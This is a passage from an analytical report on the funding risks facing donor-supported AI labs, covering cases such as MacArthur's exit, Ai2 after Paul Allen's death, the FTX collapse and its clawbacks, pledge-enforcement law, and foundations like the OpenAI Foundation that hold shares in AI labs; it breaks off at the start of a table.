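The notice seems to have helped, though other funders did not fully replace the money. Alexandra Toma, who led a network of peace and security funders, estimated in a June 2022 paper that the gap after 2023 would be around $5 million a year, counting new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. She also argued that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was so neglected. The evaluation the MacArthur Foundation published afterwards found that many core organisations had made progress on their finances, but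 also that the foundation had left "at a sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were rising.

Grantees gave a similar account in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding*. They were grateful for MacArthur's help with the transition, including in finding other donors, but said the nuclear field was having the hardest time of those MacArthur was leaving. They were probably being somewhat polite, since few organisations want to criticise such a large foundation in public. Even so, MacArthur's exit was about as considerate as exits get, and it still left a funding gap. Nuclear policy groups also spend most of their money on staff, so they can adjust to a smaller budget more easily than a lab with a computing contract.

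### The Allen Institute for AI after its founder's death

Ai2 is the most relevant of these cases because it trains language models and was for years the project of one very rich man, Paul Allen. When he died in October 2018, his estate took over the payments from his company, Vulcan, and little seems to have changed for almost seven years.

The institute was still financially fragile. In 2023 its income and costs were both about $111 million, and it ended the year with about $18 million in net assets, according to Siviq, a site that compiles tax data. If all its income had stopped then, those assets would have lasted two months at most. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* shows that Ai2 took in $206 million and spent $145 million in 2024, and that its net assets rose to $81 million, or nearly seven months of costs. Siviq lists the 2024 filing as a 990-PF, the form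 for private foundations, as one would expect of a lab with too few public donors to pass the public support test.

In August 2025 the new Fund for Science and Technology took over the estate's role. It planned to give away at least $500 million over four years, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen’s final act*. That minimum averages $125 million a year for bioscience, the environment and AI together, and Ai2 alone had spent more than that in 2024. Even if the fund paid out 5 percent of its $3.1 billion endowment each year, or $155 million, supporting Ai2 at its 2024 level would leave almost nothing for anyone else. Ai2's funding was therefore likely to change, whatever the new trustees thought of language models.

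The change became public in March 2026. Hilf told GeekWire that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left because he wanted to work on AI at a larger scale. Microsoft hired him and several colleagues within weeks. GeekWire found that by May at least ten of the institute's roughly 200 people had moved to Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team.

GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites people with knowledge of the situation who said the fund's move away from general yearly support contributed to the departures. The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

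It isn't clear how much weight to put on this. The sources were anonymous, and Microsoft could offer computing power that Ai2 could not have matched even on its old terms. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on turning raw models into useful assistants, left in June. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that changes were clearly coming after the release of Olmo 3 and that he never managed to start another big project of that kind, but he didn't blame the funding.

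Ai2 had plenty of formal notice, and in March all of its programmes for 2026 were funded. The researchers left even though their salaries were safe that year. A lab's best people can get another job in a week, so news that a donor's plans are changing may damage the lab long before the payments stop.

Ai2 still builds models, and it has found other backers. Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation are giving it $152 million over five years to build open models for science. In May 2026 it began using a computing cluster near Austin that they had paid for, GeekWire reported. That month Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in an interview published by Ai2 that open models "remain fundamental". *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published by Ai2 in December 2026, describes one of its latest releases, a research agent with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).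 The largest version of Olmo 3 had 32 billion. The agent is a long way from the frontier, though one small model doesn't prove that Ai2 has given up on bigger ones.

### When a pledge is legally binding

All of these donors could stop because they had not bound themselves to continue. A lab may be able to enforce an explicit pledge, depending on state law and the pledge's wording.

American courts generally don't enforce a promise to make a gift. They enforce promises made in exchange for something, which lawyers call consideration, and donors usually ask for nothing in return. But judges have found three ways to enforce donors' pledges.

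One way courts can enforce a pledge is to find that the donor received something in return. In 1921 Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College, in Pennsylvania, $5,000 after her death. She paid $1,000 of it early, for a scholarship fund in her name, and then withdrew the promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the rest. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), New York's highest court sided with the college. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the first payment, the college had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial, which was what Johnston received in return.

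A lab that named a research centre after its donor, or gave the donor two seats on its board, could probably make the same argument. But terms that make a pledge easier to enforce, such as board seats, may also give the donor control.

A court can also enforce a pledge because the charity relied on it. Under promissory estoppel, a promise binds if the person who made it should have expected the recipient to act on it, the recipient did so, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. New York's highest court used closely related reasoning in *I. & I. Holding Corp. v. Gainsburg* (1938), where it treated a pledge to a hospital as an offer that the hospital had accepted by carrying on its work and taking on liabilities.

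Hoping to receive the money does not count as reliance, however. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man had promised a synagogue $25,000, which it planned to spend on a library. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce the oral promise and held that putting the money in a budget was not enough to show reliance. A lab that has only entered a pledge in next year's budget may be in the same position.

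Courts in a few states skip both requirements, on the ground that charities serve the public and need to count on pledges. The leading case is *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.* (1974). The telephone company had written to a new college in Iowa that it would give $15,000 in three yearly payments, and the college later failed. The Iowa Supreme Court enforced the pledge without requiring consideration or proof of reliance. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, recommended the same rule in 1981, but most states haven't adopted it. In 1979, Maryland's highest court expressly declined to follow Iowa and held that an estate did not owe the unpaid part of a $200,000 pledge.

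Donors can keep a pledge from being enforceable by writing that it is not binding. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away at least half of their wealth, describes itself as a moral commitment and not a legal contract. The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders to give away most of their wealth is also revocable. Tax law gives donors another reason to avoid binding pledges. If a donor personally signs a binding pledge and their private foundation pays it, the foundation has settled the donor's debt, which counts as illegal self-dealing. Careful lawyers therefore have such donors sign a statement of intent, or have the foundation sign the grant agreement.

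### Why charities seldom sue

Even a charity with a good case usually doesn't sue over a broken pledge. Suing one donor may frighten the others, and the donor's friends may sit on the board. The donor might give again or leave the charity something in a will, but probably not after a lawsuit. Suing is also expensive for a charity that is already short of money, and the donor can usually afford better lawyers.

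The leading cases fit this explanation well. In the Allegheny, Massachusetts and Maryland cases, the charity was suing the estate of a dead donor, who could give nothing more. In the New York case of 1938, the plaintiff was a company that had taken over the hospital's claim, and in the Iowa case the college had already failed. A lab would be a working charity suing a living donor whose next gift it still hoped for, and none of these cases involved that situation.

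### A three-year computing contract

Suppose a donor pledges a lab $300 million in three yearly payments of $100 million. Relying on this pledge, the lab signs a three-year contract for computing capacity at $100 million a year, payable whether or not it uses the chips. The donor makes the first payment and then leaves.

The lab still owes the computing company $200 million, which the company can claim under ordinary contract law because each side promised the other something. To recover the same amount from the donor, the lab has to show that the pledge was binding. In Iowa a signed letter might be enough. In Massachusetts the lab would have to prove reliance. Its case is better than the synagogue's because it took on a liability by signing a $300 million contract, whereas the synagogue had only included the pledge in its budget. The case would be stronger if the donor knew about the contract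 before the lab signed it. If the pledge said that it was not binding, the lab would probably lose everywhere.

Even if the lab could win its suit, it might run out of money first. Musk's suit against OpenAI took about 21 months from filing to verdict, and an appeal is still to come. If the lab's suit took as long, its computing bills over that time would total $175 million. Its $50 million reserve would cover six months of those bills if it spent nothing on salaries.

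If the lab went bankrupt, its creditors might end up enforcing the pledge. Whoever wound up the lab would have a duty to collect what it was owed and no reason to worry about upsetting donors. The donor might then have to pay, but the money would go to the computing company and other creditors rather than to research.

### Should donors be free to leave?

A serious objection to binding pledges is that they would force a donor to keep funding a lab that had become dangerous. This matters especially to people who want a donor-funded lab because they worry about what AI could do. The donor might learn that the lab was ignoring its own safety tests, or was about to train a model it couldn't control. Refusing to pay would be the donor's quickest response, and may be enough to stop the work if they supply 70 percent of the budget.

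A donor who is free to leave because a lab is dangerous is also free to leave for any other reason. None of the donors in the three cases above gave danger as the reason. Leaving may not stop a lab that can raise money elsewhere. After Musk stopped his payments, OpenAI turned to Microsoft and grew much faster than it could have on gifts. A donor who leaves a dangerous lab also gives up whatever influence the money bought, and an investor who cares less about safety may gain it.

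The two aims are easier to reconcile if the agreement has separate terms for ordinary departures and emergencies. Eighteen months' notice seems about right for an ordinary departure. It matches the earlier assumption about how long it might take to replace a dominant donor and is close to the 16 months that MacArthur's grantees had before its last grant decisions. The payments could shrink during that time, as MacArthur's did, so that the lab has to start adjusting at once. The lab should not sign computing contracts that run longer than the notice period. With a three-year contract and 18 months' notice, the lab in the example could still owe $150 million that nobody had promised to cover.

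In an emergency, the donor could stop paying for training immediately but would keep paying for salaries, security and an orderly shutdown until the 18 months were up. Cutting off all funding at once could make a dangerous lab more dangerous, because it might lose the people who guard its models or sell the models to pay its debts. An outside evaluator should decide whether there is an emergency, using criteria both sides had agreed in advance. Otherwise a donor who had lost an argument over board seats could call the dispute a safety emergency. The lab would still owe money for the chips it had stopped using, so it would need the right to resell that capacity.

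## The FTX collapse: how a donor's fortune can vanish and its past gifts be reclaimed

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the charities and researchers it funded lost a donor that had not chosen to stop giving. Some had started work counting on grants that never arrived. Others had received their money, and often spent it, before learning they might have to pay it back.

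### Nine months from launch to bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019. He was worth $26 billion at his peak, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, and spoke openly about his plans to give the fortune away. In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm, launched the Future Fund to support projects that could improve humanity's long-term prospects. Safe AI development was one of its main priorities.

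The FTX Future Fund aimed to make at least $100 million in grants and investments in 2022, and in principle up to $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). It also recruited 21 part-time grantmakers from outside the fund, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program*. They typically got between $250,000 and a few million dollars each to give away within about six months.

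By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. The Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes this money as spent, but the fund's own website described it as committed. When FTX failed, the fund had not paid about $90 million of the grants it had promised, a person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg. Subtracting that from $132 million wouldn't show how much the fund had paid, because it kept making grants after June.

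FTX had publicly promised the foundation at least 1 percent of its fee revenue. The bankruptcy court later appointed a lawyer, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into the company. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024) describes grants that came instead from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's.

In early November 2022 the news outlet CoinDesk reported on FTX's ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.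 The Future Fund's grantees had no notice, whereas MacArthur's nuclear grantees had 16 months' notice before the last grant decisions.

FTX's support for AI was large, but little of it was charity. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, citing the New York Times, reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this as payment for shares. That leaves roughly $30 million for the others, or less than $500,000 each on average.

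### Promised money that never arrived

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 for his fees and living costs, and he expected the money in time for his first end-of-term bill. It still hadn't come when FTX went bankrupt. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding. He couldn't find one and left the next day, Howcroft reported.

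Kettnaker might have argued that he relied on the promise when he enrolled. But even a binding pledge is worth little once the donor is bankrupt, because the recipient has to claim alongside the donor's other creditors, and FTX owed its customers billions.

His search for a replacement is also discouraging for a lab. He needed about £45,000 a year and had eleven weeks to find it. After a donor collapses, its grantees all need money at once and the remaining donors have to choose between them, whereas grantees of a donor that chooses to stop giving can often approach others at their own pace. The 18 months that the earlier examples allowed for replacing a dominant donor may therefore be too short after a collapse.

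### Money that went back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the full amount aside. It returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs.

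ARC called this a straightforward decision because it hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would otherwise never have started. A lab that uses gifts to train models would usually be in the harder position, since it pays for computing power as it goes.

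Effective Ventures, a much bigger case, was the legal home of several charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Its British and American arms together paid $26,786,503 to the FTX bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets that FTX's new managers collected for its creditors. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equalled everything the two arms had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

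The American arm of Effective Ventures had a share of about $22.5 million. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX asked for court approval in November 2023. The British arm could repay from FTX money it still held when the exchange collapsed. For the rest, Effective Ventures used what remained of FTX's gifts and money from a donor who had agreed to this use. Effective Ventures did not name the donor, but Oliver Habryka guessed in a forum post, *Habryka's quick takes*, that it was Open Philanthropy. Money that could have supported new work went to FTX's creditors.

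FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 donations and contacted over 300 nonprofits, which had together received more than $200 million. By spring 2024, according to Cleary, the lawyers had recovered about $70 million from over 50 of these nonprofits without suing. They concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they were worth, but they worked down from the largest, and a frontier lab would be near the top of such a list.

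Well-known institutions also agreed to return money. The estate alleged that Bankman-Fried's father had directed more than $5.5 million to Stanford, where he taught law, and Fortune (2023) reported that the university would return its FTX gifts. The estate also reached a settlement in October 2024 with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity that passes on other people's money and through which Jaan Tallinn supports LawZero. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) puts this settlement and one with a bank at about $21 million in total. The bank's part was $12.77 million, so the foundation's was roughly $8 million.

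Some cases reached court. In January 2024 FTX asked the judge to approve a $16 million settlement of one lawsuit over donations (Wittenberg, 2024, *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*). That May FTX sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the suit as an action to recover a fraudulent transfer, a category that can include gifts whose recipients did nothing wrong.

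### The cost to reputation

One trustee of Effective Ventures' British arm was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund. In December 2022 the charity regulator for England and Wales opened an inquiry, which lasted 17 months.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) cleared the charity of the most serious suspicions. The other trustees had acted quickly to protect its funds, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had mishandled a conflict of interest over FTX's money. But the inquiry found that it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity began requiring new trustees to disclose potential conflicts only in October 2022, a month before the collapse. The two trustees resigned during the inquiry.

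Effective Ventures also paid for an outside investigation by the law firm Mintz, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures nevertheless decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, partly because the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of a shared structure more obvious. A lab with its main donor's staff on its board could face a similar investigation, and its leaders would have to deal with it while looking for new money.

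It is unclear how much a careful recipient could have found out beforehand. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down a $7.5 million grant while it was checking the offer. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000. Neither would tell Bloomberg why. Ridge Barker, a lawyer, told Bloomberg it was unreasonable to expect charities to catch a fraud that the venture firm Sequoia Capital and a large Canadian pension fund had missed.

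That seems fair as far as FTX's accounts go, but a lab can also learn about a donor from people other than investors. In the comments below the resignation letter by Beckstead and colleagues, several people who said they had worked at Alameda in its early days described a group of staff who left in 2018 after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm. The commenters disagreed about the details, and the complaints were not evidence of the later fraud. But a lab about to stake its future on him could have learned something by talking to his former colleagues.

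### How clawback law works

The US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate reclaim some payments the debtor made before the bankruptcy, but the estate first has to show that the money came from the debtor. Recipients may not know which account paid them. In May 2022, for example, the health charity 1Day Sooner received a $25,000 Future Fund grant from a company called North Dimension, which turned out to be one of the more than 130 FTX entities in the bankruptcy.

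Recent payments to creditors are the easiest to recover. Section 547 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate reclaim preferences, which are payments an insolvent debtor makes on existing debts that leave a creditor better off than it would have been in a liquidation. The estate can generally reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or in the year before it if the creditor was an insider such as a director. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022. The rule doesn't fit a pure gift well because the donor owed nothing, but it fits an instalment on a legally binding pledge better. A lab that insists on an enforceable pledge may therefore make the latest payments it received slightly easier to reclaim.

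Most gifts come under section 548, which covers fraudulent transfers in the two years before the filing. The estate can recover a payment if the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Even without fraud, it can recover a payment if the debtor was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A donor usually gets nothing that creditors could sell, so disputes on this second ground are mostly about whether the donor was solvent on the day of the gift. FTX's two-year period began in November 2020, and the Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all of its grants fell within the period.

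Older gifts aren't necessarily safe, because Section 544 also lets the estate use state law, which often goes back four years. Effective Ventures' American arm had received about $2.7 million from FTX-linked sources in 2018 and 2019, and the estate dropped its claims to that money as part of the settlement. A commenter on Habryka's post thought the charity had much better defences for the 2018 gifts, because they were more than four years old and Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them.

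Under the section 548(c) defence, recipients who took the money in good faith can keep it up to the value they gave in return. This rarely helps a charity, however honest it was, because the value must go to the debtor. Even if a lab spends a $10 million gift on excellent safety research that benefits the public, the donor's creditors get nothing in return.

Congress gave charities some protection in 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had tried to recover donations that members had made to their churches. The law covers gifts of up to 15 percent of the donor's gross income for the year, and larger gifts that fit the donor's usual practice. But it applies only to claims that do not involve fraud, and only when the donor is an individual, so it did little for charities that had received money from FTX's companies.

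The estate can also pursue later recipients of the money under section 550, but they can keep it if they gave value in good faith and didn't know the estate could reclaim it. A lab's researchers would usually meet this test for their salaries, as would the company that rents chips to the lab. The lab itself wouldn't, so it could owe the estate money it had already paid to them.

The estate normally has two years after the bankruptcy filing to sue, which for FTX meant until November 2024. It sued Lightcone 18 months after the filing. Recipients can therefore spend a long time not knowing whether they owe anything.

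### Why a gift is more exposed than a sale

FTX bought several companies before it collapsed, and its estate treated the sellers differently depending on what FTX had got for its money. FTX paid about $185 million for Liquid, a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange. The estate's lawyers decided not to sue over this purchase because Liquid was a successful business with a licence that was hard to get.

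FTX paid nearly $300 million for Embed, a small firm that processed share trades, after very little checking. When FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to sell Embed, the highest bid was $1 million, from Embed's founder. The estate sued the people who had received the purchase money. It also sued the founders of a Swiss company that FTX had bought for $376 million, although the company had no active business at the time. An American Bankruptcy Institute summary describes a proposed settlement in which two of the founders would buy back the assets for $32.7 million.

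The seller's risk thus depends on the price. Someone who sells a business worth $185 million for that amount has given full value, while someone who sells one worth $1 million for $300 million has mostly received a gift, at least in the eyes of creditors. A donation to a lab is the extreme case, because the donor receives nothing in return.

A lab could reduce the risk by selling its donor something of real value, such as computing time or research the donor's company needs, though the money would then be payment rather than a gift.

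### Why Anthropic kept its $500 million

FTX paid Anthropic more than twice the combined donations to the 300 or so nonprofits that the estate's lawyers contacted. Anthropic kept the cash because it had given FTX shares in return. The estate sold the shares in 2024, when they were worth much more than FTX had paid.

If the $500 million had been a gift, Anthropic might have had to repay all of it. The later rise in Anthropic's value wouldn't have helped its defence, because the creditors would have owned no shares. Its actual defence didn't depend on that rise either. Courts judge whether the two sides exchanged equal value on the day of the deal, so a fair sale of shares remains fair even if the shares later become worthless.

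Selling shares doesn't fully protect a company from having to return the money. FTX also put $475 million into Modulo Capital, an investment fund. Modulo agreed to hand back about $404 million after the collapse, according to ABI, and FTX's lawyers said Modulo had no other money to repay with. A payment described as an investment can still be reclaimed unless the investor received something worth roughly what it paid and the company acted in good faith.

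The Anthropic shares also helped charities unconnected to Anthropic. ABI reported that as the shares and the estate's cryptocurrencies rose in value, recovering money through lawsuits became less important for the estate. The AI boom thus eased the pressure on AI safety groups that had taken FTX's grants. If a lab's donor failed during an AI slump and had only AI shares left, the estate might try much harder to reclaim the donor's past gifts.

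Multiplying the percentage of Anthropic that FTX owned in 2022 by the company's latest valuation overstates what the stake would be worth today. When a company issues new shares, existing holders who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage, which investors call dilution. Suppose a holder starts with 10 percent, and the company issues new shares in three rounds that each make up a fifth of the enlarged total. The holder is left with 10 × 0.8³, or about 5.1 percent, so multiplying the latest valuation by 10 percent would give nearly twice the stake's true value. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money since 2022, so the correction for FTX's stake would be substantial.

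A lab that sells shares to a backer also takes on the risk that the backer will go bankrupt. The estate would then try to sell the shares to the highest bidder, and the lab could end up with an owner it doesn't want unless its contracts let it block the sale.

### A lab with $20 million left

Suppose a donor gives a lab $120 million in equal payments over two years and promises $60 million more. The lab has spent $100 million and has $20 million in the bank when the donor goes bankrupt. The estate might reclaim the $120 million already given, and the promised $60 million will never arrive, so the lab could lose up to $180 million, nine times its cash.

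The missing $60 million is a gap in the budget rather than a debt. The lab has been spending $50 million a year, so its $20 million would last a little under five months. Cutting costs and finding other donors in that time would be hard but perhaps possible.

The threat to the past gifts makes it much harder. If the directors spend the $20 million on salaries and the estate then sues, the lab may have no money to settle. If they set it aside, as ARC did with its grant, the lab has no money to operate from the day of the bankruptcy. It may have to wait two years to find out whether the estate will sue.

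FTX's estate had recovered about 35 percent of the money it was pursuing from nonprofits by spring 2024. At that rate the lab would owe $42 million, more than double its cash. It would probably owe more, because the average includes many small recipients whom the estate had not yet reached or had decided to leave alone. Effective Ventures repaid everything it had received in 2022. If the lab likewise repaid only the last year's gifts, it would need $60 million.

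The estate can't collect money the lab doesn't have, so it might accept less. But a frontier lab also owns chips and trained models, and a model that cost $100 million to train may be worth a lot to a competitor. An estate's managers have a duty to raise as much as they can for creditors, so they might insist that the lab sell its models, even if the lab had decided that releasing them would be unsafe.

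New donors could rescue the lab, but they will want to know whether their gifts would go to the old donor's creditors. Effective Ventures addressed this worry by promising that future donations would not pay for its settlement, which it could do because it already had the money to settle. The lab in the example would first have to persuade someone to pay for the settlement, and few donors are eager to do that.

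If the pledge was legally binding, the lab could also claim the unpaid $60 million from the estate, but this would probably achieve little. Under section 502(d) of the Code, a court won't allow a claim from someone who holds money the estate is entitled to reclaim until they return it. The estate could also challenge the pledge itself, on the ground that the donor promised $60 million and got nothing for it.

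### How much of this depends on fraud

Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Most donors are honest, and an honest donor's ruin would usually put a lab's past gifts at less risk of being reclaimed.

Suppose the donor in the example was worth $10 billion and had few debts when it gave the $120 million, and then lost 90 percent of its wealth. It would probably stop giving, and the lab would lose the promised $60 million. But with $1 billion left, the donor would have no reason to go bankrupt. Even if it did go bankrupt some years later, its estate would struggle to recover ordinary gifts the donor had made while solvent. If the donor is honest, the lab's likely loss in the example is therefore closer to $60 million than to $180 million.

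Debt can change that without any dishonesty. A donor might have $1 billion in shares and have borrowed $800 million against them. If the shares fall by 30 percent, the donor owes $100 million more than they own. They may expect the price to recover and keep giving as before. If it doesn't recover, any gift they made after the fall is at risk of being reclaimed, and the lab had no way of knowing, since labs rarely see their donors' loan agreements.

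The protection for charitable gifts may not help a frontier lab much, because it depends on the donor's income rather than wealth. A billionaire whose shares pay small dividends might have a gross income of $40 million in a year. The protection would then cover gifts of up to 15 percent of that, or $6 million, which is far less than the lab would need. A larger gift could still qualify if it was in line with the donor's past giving, but a donor who has only recently taken an interest in AI has no such record. The protection doesn't apply to gifts made through a company.

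Other harms from FTX's collapse did not depend on fraud. Kettnaker lost his place because he had begun to rely on a grant before it arrived, and he would have lost it even if FTX had failed without any fraud. A lab makes the same mistake on a larger scale when it signs a computing contract that it needs next year's gift to pay for.

The Future Fund's grantees also depended on one source even when they seemed to have several. The fund had its own staff and 21 outside grantmakers, so a researcher might have won grants from two or three people who had decided independently. But nearly all the money came from Bankman-Fried, and all of it stopped in the same week.

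His wealth was also unusually volatile. Much of it depended on the value of his own companies and of cryptocurrencies, including some that FTX or its affiliates had created. An honest founder whose fortune consists of shares in one young company could suffer a similar loss, though rarely one so sudden or complete.

An honest donor's bankruptcy is much less likely than FTX's to damage the reputations of the charities the donor funded. Nobody would open an inquiry into a charity merely because its donor had made bad investments. The moral case for giving the money back is also weaker. ARC returned its grant out of concern for people whose deposits FTX had misused, whereas an honest donor's creditors are often banks that knew the risks of lending.

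A donor's fortune usually declines with more warning when no fraud is involved. If the wealth is in a listed company, the lab can check the share price daily and slow its spending when the price falls. FTX's grantees had no comparable way to see that customers' money was missing.

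## Foundations that hold shares in AI labs

Most of the charitable money that could plausibly pay for a frontier lab consists of shares in existing labs. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). A lab that spent as much as Anthropic does on training, research and internal use would need about $12 billion a year. On paper, the foundation's assets would cover those costs for 14 years, or for about two and a half years if they tripled every year.

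The OpenAI Foundation's assets are mostly shares in OpenAI. A foundation like this would be an awkward backer for a new lab. People want a donor-funded lab partly as a counterweight to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but a foundation that holds shares in such companies gets richer when they do well. It also has to turn shares into cash before it can pay for chips or salaries.

### How the OpenAI Foundation got $167 billion

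At the end of 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit had total assets of $14.7 million, according to Grantable, a site that compiles charities' tax data. The nonprofit's tax return for that year shows gross receipts of $691,271. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that only $4,433 of this came from donations.

The nonprofit's assets then grew more than 11,000-fold in a year, almost entirely because OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit had controlled the for-profit business since 2019, but its financial claim on it was unclear. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

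The $167 billion in the tax filing also includes a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant gives the foundation significant extra equity if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in late 2040.

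The warrant is a riskier asset than the shares. Suppose OpenAI's shares cost $100 each at the restructuring and the warrant's set price is $1,000. If the shares trade at $1,200 in 2040, the foundation gains $200 for every share the warrant covers. If they trade at $900, which is 25 percent lower, it gains nothing. A lab that needs chips in the next few years can't count on the warrant unless the foundation finds a way to sell it early.

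The foundation's holding has almost certainly gained value since the end of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). The gain is hard to estimate because the 26 percent figure describes the stake on the day the restructuring closed, and any shares OpenAI has issued since may have diluted it.

Some critics thought the nonprofit deserved much more. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with over 50 percent. He reasoned that the company could be worth trillions if advanced AI goes well, and that the nonprofit was selling its claim to that future value cheaply. OpenAI answered that the warrant would give the foundation more shares if the company did very well. Either way, nearly all the foundation's wealth would depend on one company.

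### What the foundation gives away

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are growing quickly from a very low base. The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes recipients that train young people for technology jobs, support veterans' mental health and teach people about AI.

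The foundation has promised far larger sums. On the day of the restructuring, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). He gave no date for spending the money. In March 2026 the foundation said it would grant at least $1 billion within about a year. 金融界 reported that by early December the foundation had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars.

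At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. The full sum would pay for about two years of research at a lab of Anthropic's size, but nothing in the announcement suggests the foundation plans to fund a rival frontier lab. A safety-focused lab might qualify for a grant from the AI resilience programme. That programme also covers biological threats and young people's safety online, so the lab would compete with very different projects.

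US tax law doesn't require the foundation to give money away faster. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Public charities have no such minimum, and the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity despite its new name. Its new wealth wouldn't count in the public support test, because the test ignores gains on investments.

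If the tax authorities reclassified the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation, it might have to sell part of its stake in OpenAI, because the law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 percent of a company's voting shares. The foundation could argue that controlling OpenAI is itself charitable work, which might exempt the shares from both this limit and the payout rule. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the money, but that it is equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended.

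The foundation would also find it hard to spend faster. Its average grant in 2025 was about $195,000, so giving away $8 billion a year would take about 41,000 grants of that size. In March 2026 it was still looking for an executive director. A frontier lab is one of the few grantees that could use several billion dollars at once, which may be the best practical argument for the foundation to consider funding one.

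OpenAI says holding shares lets its charitable giving grow with the company. Nonprofit advocates told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the consequences would reach far beyond OpenAI, because the country's largest nonprofit could set a precedent for a new form of corporate philanthropy. A year after OpenAI's restructuring, Anthropic announced a large charitable shareholding in a different legal form.

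### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic plans to give away shares through a company-owned fund, employee donations and founder donations. Together, these will eventually account for roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah). The table uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and values the shares at $83 each, the listing price Anthropic set on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. The market price has changed a good deal since.

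| Channel | Shares | Value at $83 | Who decides | When the shares can move |
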